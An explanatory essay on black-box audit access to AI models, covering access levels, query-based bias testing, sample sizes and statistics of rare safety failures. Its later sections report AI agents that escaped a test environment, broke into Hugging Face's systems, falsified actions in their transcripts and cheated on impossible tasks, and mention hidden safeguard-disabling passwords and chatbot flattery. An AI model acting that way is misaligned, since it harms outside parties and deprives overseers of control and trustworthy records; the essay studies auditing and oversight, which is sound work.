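# Black-box audit access to deployed AI models: query-only access, standardised audits and their costs

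## What black-box access to a deployed model means

An AI audit is a systematic test of an AI system against criteria set in advance. Auditors check, for example, whether a system discriminates against some of the people it is used to assess, or whether it behaves as its maker claims. In a black-box audit, the auditor sends inputs to the system and reads the outputs, but cannot see how the system produces them.

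Hiring is a convenient example because economists have long tested employers this way, sending them pairs of fictitious applications that differ only in the applicant's name and counting who gets called back. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) applied this method to fourteen large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. They took about 6,000 real American job postings and wrote four pairs of applicant profiles for each. Both applicants in a pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, but one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively White one. Each query (one input sent to a model) contained an instruction to act as a hiring manager, the posting, and one applicant's profile. The output was one word, "yes" or "no", for whether to call the applicant for a phone screen.

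Only pairs where the two applicants got different answers carry information about bias. With GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, there were 953 pairs in which only the White-named applicant got a yes and 443 in which only the Black-named applicant did. The difference is 510 pairs out of 24,024, a gap of 2.12 percentage points. None of the thirteen models released in 2024 or later significantly favoured White names. Nine favoured Black names, by up to 3.01 points, though two of those nine results would no longer be significant after correcting for testing fourteen models.

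In this example, OpenAI is the provider, the company that develops or operates the audited system. The three researchers are external auditors because they work outside the provider, at the Chinese University of Hong Kong. Their criterion was that two applicants who differ only in name should fare equally well.

An auditor needs to fix the criterion before testing, because the same results can pass one test of fairness and fail another. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) gives the example of COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica argued that COMPAS was biased because its false alarm rates differed between Black and White defendants. The developer replied that the scores were calibrated, so that a given score meant the same risk in either group. More data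 would not have settled the dispute, because the two sides were using different tests of fairness.

### What an auditor may see

To build a model, a developer collects training data, picks an architecture (the model's parts and how they connect) and runs a training procedure, which adjusts a very large set of numbers called weights until the outputs suit the developer's aims. An auditor could ask to see any of this. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) covers the options for access, from the data to the finished model. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) adds outside-the-box access, a category for the material around the model.

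| Form of access | What the auditor can see or do | What that could mean for a hiring model |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Read the examples from which the model learned | Find groups that the past applications under-represent |
| Training procedure | Read the goals and settings that steered the learning | Learn whether the developer rewarded agreement with past recruiters |
| Architecture without weights | See the parts, their connections, and the kinds of input and output | Learn that one component sorts applicants by job type before another scores them |
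| Black-box | Choose inputs and read outputs | Get a yes or no for each invented applicant |
| Output probabilities | Also see how likely each possible output was | Tell a narrow yes from a confident one |
| Fine-tuning | Train the model further on the auditor's own data | Check whether a little extra training brings out a hidden bias |
| White-box | Inspect the weights and the activations, the intermediate values that the model computes for each input | Look for traces of an applicant's race in the model's calculations |
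| Outside-the-box | Read documents, code, data, logs and internal test results, and question staff | Compare the provider's own bias tests with its public claims |

Casper and colleagues' definition of outside-the-box access also covers training data and training procedure. These have their own rows because a provider can disclose one and withhold everything else, and a single disclosure can be quite revealing. Cen and Alur give the example of Facebook's News Feed, where around 2017 one of the ranking formulas gave an emoji reaction five times the weight of a "like". The company's own data scientists found that posts drawing the angry emoji were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, but the public learned of this only in 2021, from a whistleblower. An auditor with access to the training procedure could have seen the weight, but could only have guessed at its effect on people's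 feeds without examining the running system.

A system's architecture can also be partly informative. When X, formerly Twitter, published the outline of its recommendation system, outsiders learned that about half of the posts in a user's feed came from accounts the user did not follow. But they could not work out from the outline which posts a given user would get.

Grey-box access, the usual name for the middle of the table, is black-box access plus partial internal signals, such as output probabilities. Writers disagree about its limits. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, count some fine-tuning as grey-box access, whereas Casper and colleagues reserve fine-tuning for auditors with white-box or nearly white-box access. Many recent models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer. Charnock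 and colleagues treat seeing that reasoning as black-box access, while Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, treat it as grey-box. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), a proposal for investigating AI incidents, uses "grey-box" to mean having logs, instructions and records of tool use, but not the model's internals. Definitions of white-box access also differ, as Brundage and colleagues include the training data and Cen and Alur typically do not.

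So readers learn little from a report that an auditor had "grey-box access" unless it also lists what the auditor could see. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) avoids this ambiguity with a numbered scale. At level 0, the auditor sees only the model's output. Level 1 adds the model's raw scores or probabilities, and each further level adds one internal layer, starting with the one nearest the output.

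### The model and the deployed system

People usually use an AI model through a deployed system, which wraps one or more models in other software. The operator usually adds a system prompt, which contains standing instructions that the model receives along with each user's message. Filters may block some inputs or outputs. The system may also give the model tools such as web search, use a user's earlier conversations to personalise its answers, or route different requests to different models. The production model is the version that ordinary users reach, with its instructions and filters in place.

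A hiring product can have many such layers. Cen and Alur sketch one in which software sorts applicants into job categories, scores each applicant between 0 and 1 with a suitable algorithm, and turns the score into a recommendation using a cut-off. Bias could enter at any of these steps, so an auditor who tested only the scoring model would miss bias from the sorting or the cut-off.

This limits what the paired-applicant study can show. Gao and colleagues wrote the hiring instruction themselves and sent it to general-purpose models, so their results describe how those models respond to that instruction. They mention the lawsuit against Workday and say that virtually all Fortune 500 companies use its screening software. In June 2026 a federal judge in California ruled that Workday must face class-action claims of discrimination against Black, female and older applicants. The gap in GPT-3.5-turbo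 is no evidence either way about whether Workday's product discriminates. To find that out, someone would have to query the product or study its past decisions.

One drawback of testing the whole system, Casper and colleagues point out, is that an auditor with black-box access cannot examine the filters separately. If a chatbot declines to explain how to make a poison, the model may have refused, or a filter may have blocked a model that would have answered. The difference matters a good deal to an auditor who wants to know what happens if somebody gets around the filter.

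### Three channels for a query

An auditor can query a model through the consumer product, which is the website or app that the public uses, or through the commercial API (application programming interface), a paid connection that lets other companies' software send queries automatically. Some providers also open a dedicated channel for auditors. The audit endpoint is whichever of these interfaces the auditor queries, and ordinary users may not have access to it.

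Researchers tend to choose the API because a script can send thousands of queries through it and control the settings. Gao and colleagues used it through intermediaries that resell access to many companies' models. However, API responses may differ from what the public sees. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) compared the same kinds of long conversation with ChatGPT-4o through the API and the consumer product, with a second AI model playing a user who was drifting into delusion. Harmful behaviours such as flattery and reinforcement of the delusion were nearly twice as intense through the API, although OpenAI's documentation described that API model as a way to evaluate the consumer version.

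Developers can deliberately make a dedicated endpoint different from the public product. OpenAI (2026) wrote in August that some outside tests of its models' hacking ability use custom configurations with lowered safeguards to measure underlying capability. It has also given outside teams early versions of its models before release, starting with GPT-4. Charnock and colleagues explain that safeguards in the public version can hide what a model is able to do, and that query limits can leave the auditor with too few results for firm statistics. A version without safeguards is suitable for testing how dangerous a model could be, but not for testing how the product treats job applicants or distressed teenagers. All these tests count as black-box access, so readers can't tell from that label alone which version the auditor tested.

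### Who audits, and with which inputs

Internal auditors work for the provider. External auditors are outsiders, though the provider may still choose and pay them, as companies do with the accountants who check their books. Regulators, journalists, academics and non-profit groups can also audit a system without being paid by its provider, and sometimes without the provider knowing. Cen and Alur use "external" only for outsiders the provider hires and call the rest "third-party". Brundage and colleagues use "third-party" more broadly, and discuss how to make such auditors less dependent on the companies that pay them. Because writers use these terms differently, it is safest to check who paid for any outside audit.

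An auditor's access tends to depend on its relationship with the provider. In Vadlamani and colleagues' scheme, internal teams typically have white-box access, trusted outside firms have grey-box access, and regulators have one or the other. Independent researchers and ordinary users have black-box access. Brundage and colleagues also observe that most outside assessments rely on public information and publicly accessible products. The auditors with the least reason to please a provider therefore usually have the least access. Embedded assessment is an attempt to change this by having outsiders work inside the company with access close to an employee's.

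Audits also differ in where their inputs come from. A retrospective audit examines records of a system's past decisions, and the auditors may not send any queries. A prospective audit takes place before release, or tests the system on cases that have not yet come up, as the study of invented applicants did. Its auditors need to query the system but don't need its records.

New York City's Local Law 144, in force since 2023, bars employers from using automated hiring tools unless an independent auditor has checked them for bias within the past year. Auditors must compare selection rates by sex and by race or ethnicity using historical data, and may use invented test data only where the historical data are too scarce for a statistically significant result. They may not infer an applicant's race or sex, so applicants who didn't report one are excluded from the corresponding comparison. Cen and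 Alur note that these exclusions can leave even a large archive with too little usable data, in which case the auditor needs test cases and must be able to query the tool. The rules also don't specify whether the audit should cover the tool alone or the whole hiring decision around it.

Past records describe real applicants, but those applicants differed in many ways at once, and an auditor cannot resubmit one of them under another name. An auditor who invents the inputs can change only the name, but the invented applicants may not resemble anyone who actually applies.

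### The dispute in late 2026

These distinctions matter more now that AI companies are promising outside audits without an agreed standard for what an auditor may see. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, published in September 2026, reports on a proposal by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to embed outside evaluators in the leading AI companies. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that auditors primarily need access to people, and that a million documents can be as useless as none. Charnock and colleagues found that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access and that AEF-1, a standard for outside evaluations, calls for "sufficient" technical access. Neither specifies what kind of access an auditor needs in which circumstances.

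In practice the provider has had a large say in what outside investigators can examine and publish. Goyal and colleagues describe a case in which autonomous OpenAI agents escaped a testing environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In the only external investigation, three researchers worked for six days at OpenAI's offices on seven questions agreed beforehand, and OpenAI could redact any non-public information from their report. The researchers could not query the main model involved in the break-in, although Cen and Alur had proposed two years earlier that every auditor should get at least black-box access.

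## The argument that query access is the minimum

Cen and Alur reached that proposal by comparing what an auditor could learn from each part of a model's development. Their argument has four premises:

1. An audit needs evidence about the specific system under audit.
2. The training data, the training procedure and the architecture leave that system's behaviour open, because the same ones can produce models that behave differently.
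3. Only access to the trained model closes this gap.
4. Black-box access is the weakest form of access to the trained model.

Cen and Alur conclude that every auditor should get at least black-box access. Their premises don't fully support this, because they show at most that an audit needs queries, and someone could accept that and still think the burden on the provider too great. So they add four practical claims: queries expose little of the provider's technology or data, an auditor can use them to test situations that have not yet arisen, one test can serve many models, and tests are easy to repeat. *Auditing AI*, by Cen, Fabrizio and colleagues, gives an earlier version of the argument and compares black-box access to crash-testing a car. An auditor with full access could also inspect every component.

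### What the training materials leave open

The argument depends most on model multiplicity, the fact that the same data and training method can produce models that behave differently. Suppose a company trains a hiring model on 1,000 past applicants. Everyone it hired had a coding certificate and lived near the office, and everyone it rejected had neither. A model that uses only the certificate reproduces all 1,000 decisions, and so does a model that uses only the address, but they give different results for an applicant who has the certificate and lives an hour away. If addresses in that city correlate with race, one model may discriminate where the other doesn't, and an auditor who reads the training data cannot tell which one the company has. Which model training produces may depend on something as arbitrary as the random numbers used to start it.

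Developers' choices widen the range further. Goyal and colleagues needed a supply of models with different amounts of bias for their experiments on auditing, so they trained 1,650 small classifiers to minimise

prediction error + α × (gap between the two groups' average predictions)².

Training penalised the gap when α was positive and rewarded it when α was negative. The eleven values of α ranged from −0.8 to 0.8. An auditor who saw only the data for one of these models would find no evidence of α. One who saw the training procedure would know whether the developer had penalised or rewarded the gap, but would still have to run the model to learn how large the gap was.

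This premise is most likely to hold when applied to each kind of material separately. Together, the exact data, code, settings and random seeds would determine the model, apart from small differences between computers, so someone who had them all could in principle train it again. But retraining a large model takes enormous resources, and the provider would already have handed over far more than answers to queries. The exception therefore only slightly weakens Cen and Alur's argument.

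The first premise holds for audits of what a system does, including most tests for discrimination or dangerous abilities, but not for all audits. Cen and Alur, in *Access and Evidence in AI Auditing*, list several laws that require audits or similar assessments. Under the European Union's data protection law, an organisation must describe high-risk data processing, its purposes and its dangers before starting. California's privacy law provides for audits of how well a business protects personal information. An auditor could do neither job by querying a model. Cen, Fabrizio and colleagues also concede that tests of the finished model don't cover the developer's intentions and methods, which a rejected applicant may want to examine.

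### Whether records could do instead

A log of a system's past decisions also provides evidence about that specific system, even without access to the trained model. Model multiplicity doesn't weaken this evidence, because the log records what this model did with the inputs it received. The US telecommunications agency NTIA accepts in *AI System Access for Researchers and Other Third Parties* that input and output data may be enough for a researcher to find out whether an application has produced unlawful discrimination. NTIA calls this black-box access, although a researcher who only receives records cannot choose the inputs.

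A log is often better evidence than queries about past decisions. It contains the decisions whose legality is in dispute, and it covers real applicants and the whole system, including any filters and cut-offs the operator had in place. An auditor who queries the tool a year later may be testing a different version.

Logs are much less useful for predicting what a system would do. If nobody over 60 applied last year, the log contains nothing on how the tool scores people over 60. A new product has no log, so an auditor testing it before release needs queries or deeper access. An auditor who relies on logs also has to trust that the provider kept complete records and handed all of them over.

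The corrected third premise is that an auditor needs access to the trained model to find out what it would do in cases that are not on record. It is narrower than the original, but it still covers every test before release and every test of a rare event.

### When query results match what users get

Cen and Alur describe the results of black-box testing as guaranteed to match the model's real behaviour. Cen, Fabrizio and colleagues likewise write that access to a trained model lets an auditor "unambiguously determine" how it would behave under different conditions. Both statements need a condition. Write P_audit(y | x) for the probability that the audit endpoint returns output y for input x, and P_user(y | x) for the probability that an ordinary user would get y. The auditor's results describe what users get only if

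P_audit(y | x) = P_user(y | x)

for every input x that matters to the audit. Here x has to include everything in the deployed system that affects the answer, from the system prompt to the user's earlier conversations.

An auditor who queries only the model usually leaves some of this out. Kirgis and colleagues' comparison of ChatGPT-4o showed that the API and the consumer product can behave quite differently even when no one has cheated. A provider could also break the condition on purpose by answering the auditor from a better-behaved model. Even if the two probabilities are equal on the day of the audit, they may differ after the next update.

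The guarantee covers only the system that answered, the inputs the auditor sent and the time of the test. Any claim about other inputs is an inference from a sample. This is still more than an auditor can get from the training data, because it is hard to be certain from that data how the model will answer even one input.

### How weak, and how cheap, black-box access is

There are weaker forms of access to a trained model. For example, an auditor could give the provider a list of test inputs and receive only the totals, or the provider could allow only a limited number of queries. Cen, Fabrizio and colleagues suggest that a limit might be appropriate because anyone with unlimited queries could in theory reconstruct the model.

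A low query cap can prevent an audit from detecting bias. In the hiring study by Gao and colleagues, GPT-3.5-turbo treated the two applicants differently in about 6% of pairs. A hundred queries make fifty pairs, of which about three would show a difference. That is far too few to distinguish a bias of this size from chance. A rule that entitled auditors to "black-box access" without specifying a number of queries could therefore give them too few to be useful.

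The cap also complicates the claim that queries expose little. If a company already sells access to its model, an auditor with ordinary query access adds almost no exposure, because paying customers can learn the same things. If the company keeps the model to itself, every answer reveals something new. Goyal and colleagues point out that people have used ordinary API access to extract training data and to copy leading models' abilities into their own. A provider can reduce this risk by allowing fewer queries, but the auditor then gets less evidence.

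The claim that one test can serve many models has good support, within limits. Gao and colleagues put the same applicants to fourteen models without knowing how any of them worked. But all fourteen take text and return text. A screening tool that accepts only a form with fixed fields would need a different test, even if the criterion stayed the same. Knowing nothing about a system also makes it harder to decide what to ask, as Cen and Alur acknowledge. In their example, a product sorts applicants by job type before scoring them. An auditor who didn't know about the sorting step would probably not design a test for it.

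An auditor can rerun a script with little effort, but only while the provider keeps the model available.

### Necessary condition or legal floor

Auditors need query access to determine how a system would behave in new situations. They can answer some other questions from records or documents alone, so query access is not a "minimum" in the sense that every worthwhile audit requires it.

The minimum can also mean a legal floor: access that every auditor is entitled to, whether or not a particular audit needs it. This reading is easier to defend, because auditors often discover midway what they need to test, and queries cost most providers less than any other access to the finished model. Cen, Fabrizio and colleagues ask for the least access that makes an audit effective, partly because they want demands to be realistic. They expect companies to refuse outsiders unfettered access because it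 would mean giving up trade secrets and inviting scrutiny.

The outside review of the Hugging Face breach tests both readings, because the reviewers had a lot of material but could not query the model that mattered most. METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, describes the terms in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two of its employees and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, reached an agreement with OpenAI on July 29. They planned to spend two days at OpenAI's offices but spent six, because OpenAI invited them back twice to look at more data. METR took no payment, though it accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis.

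| Form of access | What the reviewers had |
|---|---|
| Queries to the main model, responsible for about 95% of the agents | None |
| Queries to GPT-5.6 Sol, responsible for about 5% | Yes, with unusually high usage limits |
| Records of the agents' actions and written reasoning | About 1,300 transcripts, which OpenAI said were unredacted |
| Messages between agents | More than 70,000 messages and files |
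| Staff | Conversations in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers |
| OpenAI's own infrastructure | No direct access, but they could request data |

OpenAI calls the main model HPIM, for "highly-persistent internal model", and describes it as a research model it did not intend to release. After the breach, the company deactivated and encrypted the model, and told the reviewers that its own researchers could not use it either.

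The seven agreed questions covered:

- which models took part
- what instructions the agents had
- what they did, and in what order
- how they reasoned
- whether they hid their actions
- whether they worked together
- whether the test they were taking had contributed

OpenAI asked for the last of these. The agreement excluded the questions of whether the breach was part of a wider pattern, how the behaviour arose in training, and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. It also excluded how effective OpenAI's safeguards and its own investigation were.

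For most of the seven questions, the reviewers did not need to query HPIM. They could use the records to estimate how many agents had joined in, put the events in order and read the reasoning that the agents wrote at the time. Querying the model in August could not have established what its copies did in July. But the records were imperfect, as agents had falsified some actions in over 7% of the transcripts, apparently as small experiments, and most transcripts lacked some activity. The reviewers also had so much text that they had to delegate most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, and they warned that they had not always caught its mistakes.

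Queries would have helped most in determining whether the test contributed to the agents' behaviour. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a set of hacking tasks, and its developers estimate that 30–40% of the target programs are impossible to break into by the intended route. METR concluded that impossible tasks drive agents to look for ways to cheat. The transcripts make this believable, but the direct check would be to give HPIM only the possible tasks and see whether the behaviour stopped. A commenter on the LessWrong forum's copy of the report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, complained that the reviewers apparently could not run such experiments. The excluded question about worse behaviour in other circumstances calls for queries even more clearly, because it concerns situations that had not arisen.

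Even then, ordinary queries might not have been enough. About 1,200 agents had exchanged messages over several days, which nobody could recreate by prompting a single copy of the model. The reviewers would have needed to run many copies together in a rebuilt test environment. This would still count as black-box access, but it is a much larger request than a connection to a chatbot.

So the case is evidence against query access being necessary, but it gives qualified support to making it a legal minimum. A rule that guaranteed only query access would have given the reviewers what they lacked, but not the records and interviews they relied on. It would also have had to stop the provider from restricting access to the model, or at least make an exception for investigators. OpenAI may have had sound security reasons for the restriction, although some LessWrong commenters suspected that it wanted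 to protect research secrets. METR wants more than query access. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, it is calling for outside experts to be able to run the models involved in serious incidents and analyse their training data.

The strongest reason for making access a right is probably the reviewers' dependence on OpenAI's consent. OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the published report except the scope and terms of the engagement. It limited direct excerpts of the agents' reasoning to thirty, down from over a hundred in the private version, and removed some details of how HPIM was trained and used. METR states that, except where noted in the report, the redactions left out nothing important to its conclusions. It stands by its findings, but discloses that worry about discouraging companies from inviting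 outsiders in future affected its judgement calls in drafting and redaction. A commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* objected that METR's access to future incidents depends entirely on OpenAI's goodwill. A legal minimum would reduce that dependence for queries, but not for anything else.

### Whether the floor becomes a ceiling

The main worry about a legal minimum is that companies will give auditors no more than it requires. A provider that has met the minimum can tell an auditor who asks for documents or internal signals that the law requires neither. Limited access was already the norm without such a law. Casper and colleagues, who argue that black-box access is insufficient for rigorous audits, observed in 2024 that audits of the most advanced systems had mostly relied on it.

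Some companies have since given evaluators much more than query access. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each provided access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that in October Anthropic gave METR staff equipment, office space and the use of internal tools, but kept the right to require redactions of certain sensitive findings.

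These arrangements show that some auditors can get more than query access. But they were voluntary, and both gave access to the same organisation. A university researcher who wants to examine hiring software can't count on a similar invitation and may well get only the legal minimum. The arrangements also don't show whether a legal minimum would make companies less willing to offer more, because they weren't made in response to one.

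Cen and Alur treat black-box access as the minimum for an audit, but write that it can be "inefficient (or ineffective)" on its own. Cen and colleagues recommend adding limited, carefully chosen access to the training data, procedure and architecture, perhaps with different requirements for companies of different sizes. To decide how much more access an auditor needs, Cen and Alur use hypothesis testing, the statistical method for judging whether evidence is strong enough to overturn a starting presumption. The auditor must first choose whether to presume that the system complies with the rules, and that choice determines which side must produce the evidence.

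## What a set of queries can prove

An auditor who has finished querying a system has a list of inputs and outputs, and still has to reach a verdict. Cen and Alur treat this step as a hypothesis test. They call the system f and express the requirement as a function g, defined so that the system complies if and only if g(f) ≤ 0. Suppose the rules let a hiring tool accept two groups of applicants at rates that differ by at most η. Then

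g(f) = |acceptance rate of group 1 − acceptance rate of group 2| − η.

The demographic parity gap is the difference between the two groups' acceptance rates, and g(f) is that gap minus η. If η is 5 percentage points and the tool accepts 50% of one group and 42% of the other, the gap is 8 points and g(f) is 3 points, so the tool breaks the rule.

The auditor sees the tool's answers for only some applicants, and so has to estimate g(f). In Cen and Alur's scheme this takes:

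- evidence, meaning the query results and anything else the auditor has obtained
- a decision rule that turns the evidence into a verdict
- a tolerance, which is how often the auditor accepts being wrong
- a set of assumptions about how the evidence arose, such as which population of applicants the inputs represent

Without the assumptions, nobody can calculate how often the decision rule would go wrong.

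### The burden of proof

If the auditor presumes that a tool complies with the rule, the tool passes unless the evidence shows a violation. A 5% tolerance then limits the chance of failing a provider that follows the rule. If the auditor presumes a violation, the tool fails unless the evidence shows compliance, and the same tolerance limits the chance of passing a provider that breaks the rule.

Suppose an auditor submits 385 applicants from each of two groups, and the tool accepts 50% of one group and 44% of the other. The measured gap is 6 points, with a 95% confidence interval (the range of true gaps that fit the data reasonably well) from about −1 to 13 points. If the legal limit is 5 points, the true gap could be legal or illegal. The verdict would then depend on the auditor's starting presumption, because the tool would have to pass if the auditor presumed compliance and fail if the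 auditor presumed a violation.

The presumption also affects a provider's incentive to be open. Cen and Alur point out that a provider presumed compliant has no incentive to disclose anything, since it passes by default. A provider presumed to be in violation wants the auditor to have enough evidence to clear it, so it would probably allow a generous number of queries.

This can be hard on honest providers. If acceptance rates are near 50% and the limit on the gap is 5 percentage points, the provider of a tool with no gap needs about 2,100 queries per group for an 80% chance that the confidence interval lies wholly within the limit. A tool with a 4-point gap also complies, but its provider would need about 39,000 queries per group. If the rules allowed no gap, no provider could meet the burden of proof, because a finite sample cannot show that a gap is exactly zero.

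### Why a clean result is not proof of compliance

When a test finds no violation, there may be none, or the test may have missed it. Gan (2025), in *Impact of Sample Size and Its Estimation in Medical Research*, says that a small sample or noisy data can hide a real effect in a medical trial, and that statistical evidence alone cannot tell the two explanations apart. Cen and Alur see a related problem in New York City's hiring-tool law, which requires "statistically significant" results without specifying what the auditor should presume. A significant result can only count against a presumption, so an auditor who presumes compliance cannot get a significant result in favour of it.

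In *Audit Me If You Can*, Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues (2026) prefer auditors to report the interval rather than just a pass or fail. A regulator could then declare a violation only if the whole interval lies above the legal limit. In the example above, readers would at least see that 385 queries per group had left the result very uncertain.

### How many queries a comparison takes

Researchers usually plan a study around a 5% chance of a false alarm and 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a difference of a given size if it exists. For comparing two acceptance rates p₁ and p₂, Naqvi, Divvi and colleagues (2026), in *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research*, give the standard formula. With those two conventions filled in, it is

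n per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

Telling a 50% rate from a 40% rate takes about 385 queries per group, and telling 50% from 45% takes about 1,560. Halving the gap roughly quadruples the number of queries because the sample-size formula divides by the square of the gap.

These figures assume that the two groups consist of unrelated applicants. Matched pairs can require far fewer queries. To detect the 2.12-point gap that Gao and colleagues found in GPT-3.5-turbo, an auditor using unrelated applicants would need about 8,700 per group, or 17,400 queries, if acceptance rates were near 50%. But both applicants got the same answer in about 94% of the study's matched pairs. With so little noise, an auditor could meet the same standard with only about 1,000 pairs, or 2,000 queries.

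Auditors don't have to accept the conventional error rates. An audit with the usual 80% power misses one in five violations of the size it was designed to find. According to Naqvi and colleagues, the statistician Jacob Cohen chose 80% because he considered a false alarm about four times as serious as a miss, and he meant it as a default for behavioural research. A regulator worried about discrimination might well weigh the two errors differently.

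An audit that makes many comparisons will also produce false alarms by chance. If a compliant system faces twenty independent tests, each with a 5% false alarm rate, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests, so each test has to meet a 0.25% threshold. Telling a 50% rate from a 40% rate then takes about 730 queries per group instead of 385.

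Correcting for repeated audits is harder. Cen and Alur note that the number of audits may be unknown in advance, and that reusing the same data across audits invalidates the usual guarantees. If the audit presumes a violation, repeating it helps the provider. A tool just over the limit has up to a 5% chance of passing each time, so a provider that could retake the audit twenty times would have up to a 64% chance of passing at least once.

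### Rare failures

Many safety audits look for failures that should almost never happen, such as a chatbot explaining how to build a weapon. If the failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent queries is (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, so an auditor who sees no failures can be 95% confident that the rate is below 3/n. Drug-safety specialists use the same "rule of three" for side effects that did not appear in a trial, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains.

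To rule out a failure rate of one in 100,000, an auditor needs about 300,000 queries without a failure. Even then, a service that received a million such requests a day could produce up to ten failures daily.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculated how often a flawed model would get a clean result by luck:

| True failure rate | 520 queries | 2,100 queries | 10,000 queries | 100,000 queries |
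|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59.4% | 12.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% | 0.0% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 97.9% | 90.5% | 36.8% |

The left-hand column matches the size of AdvBench, a widely used public set of harmful requests, and 2,100 is the size of the largest test set Kaur reviewed. So public test sets are large enough to catch failures that happen 1% of the time, but a clean result on AdvBench is almost no evidence about failures that happen once in 10,000 requests. Kaur, who works at a company's research lab, argues on this basis that critics are wrong to dismiss safety benchmarks altogether.

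The amount of evidence needed depends on how bad a mistake would be. Kaur considers a regulator who starts from even odds and thinks releasing an unsafe model is a hundred times worse than delaying a safe one. This regulator needs 915 answers with no failures to conclude that the failure rate is 0.5% rather than 1%, and 92,097 to conclude that it is 0.005% rather than 0.01%.

All these numbers are calculated as if the queries were independent, but queries in test sets often aren't. Test writers tend to produce many variants of a few templates, and a model that refuses one variant will probably refuse the next. The usual correction divides the number of queries by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of variants per template and ρ is the correlation between their results. With ten variants per template and a correlation of 0.1, 520 prompts provide about as much information as 274 independent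 ones.

### Averages and worst cases

Random sampling is a good way to estimate averages. The error in an estimated acceptance rate depends on the number of queries and hardly at all on the number of possible inputs, so a random sample of 2,000 applicants gives about as accurate an estimate for a population of a billion as for a million. A fairness gap is a difference between two averages, which Goyal and colleagues suggest is why extra queries helped their simulated auditors more than seeing the model's internals did.

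Some requirements concern the worst case instead. Cen and Alur give the example of a limit on the greatest harm that any output may cause:

g(f) = (largest harm over all inputs) − η.

A single bad input breaks this rule. If a developer has hidden a password that switches off a model's safeguards, random prompts will almost never contain it. In *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?*, Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024) observe that an auditor who looks for instances of misconduct would have to test every possible input to prove there are none. The rule of three doesn't help, because it only shows that failures are rare.

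Auditors therefore search deliberately for worst cases, a practice called red teaming. A successful search proves that the system can fail, but not how often it does. An unsuccessful search is harder to interpret. Kaur shows that its value as evidence depends on how often the same search would succeed against a dangerous model and how often against an acceptable one. In an invented example, a team gets harmful output from 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones. One unsuccessful search by this team is as strong evidence of safety as about 4,400 clean answers to fixed prompts, if those answers are used to distinguish a failure rate of one in 1,000 from one in 2,000. If the team would instead succeed against 85% of acceptable models, five unsuccessful searches together would be weaker evidence than the single search in the first case.

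To measure its success rate, a team has to try its methods on a model known to be dangerous. Kaur says developers routinely build such models but almost never report the results. Teams can also easily overcount their trials. A hundred prompts from an expert count as one trial if each prompt is based on the last answer.

Another approach is to extrapolate from a small test to a large deployment. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) uses the statistics of extreme values to do this for deployments up to a thousand times the size of the test. The forecasts depend on users sending the same kinds of queries as the testers did, but people looking for a way around the safeguards may send different ones.

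### Random outputs

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can get a refusal one time and a harmful answer the next. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent 313 harmful requests to five fairly small models. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose the likeliest next word, it gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the requests. With random sampling and 10,000 attempts per request, 74.0% of the requests got at least one harmful answer. For Qwen2.5-7B, the figures were 1.6% and 63.9%, so a comparison based on single answers would have rated the two models equally safe.

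An automated judge decided which answers were harmful, which is a weakness at this scale. If it wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, those errors alone would cause most requests to be counted as producing a harmful answer. However, the figure for Olmo-3-7B was only 17.9% under the same judge, which suggests that judging errors don't explain most of the increase.

Auditors often take far fewer samples. In *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026), 81.7% of the combinations of prompt and model produced no failure in three attempts. This is weak evidence about any one prompt, because a prompt that fails 10% of the time will still produce three clean answers 73% of the time. With 95% confidence, three clean answers rule out only failure rates above 63%.

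Whether an auditor should use a limited number of queries on new prompts or repeated ones depends on what the auditor wants to measure. New prompts are better for estimating the average failure rate across users' requests, because answers to the same prompt tend to resemble each other. To find out how often one particularly dangerous request gets through, the auditor has to repeat that request.

Auditors need to report which of these they measured. Kaur gives the example of Anthropic's documentation for Claude 2, in which the company reported that four of 328 prompts produced a response worse than a standard refusal. The company sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, but did not report how many were harmful. A reader can work out the failure rate per prompt but not per response, which is the rate users would experience.

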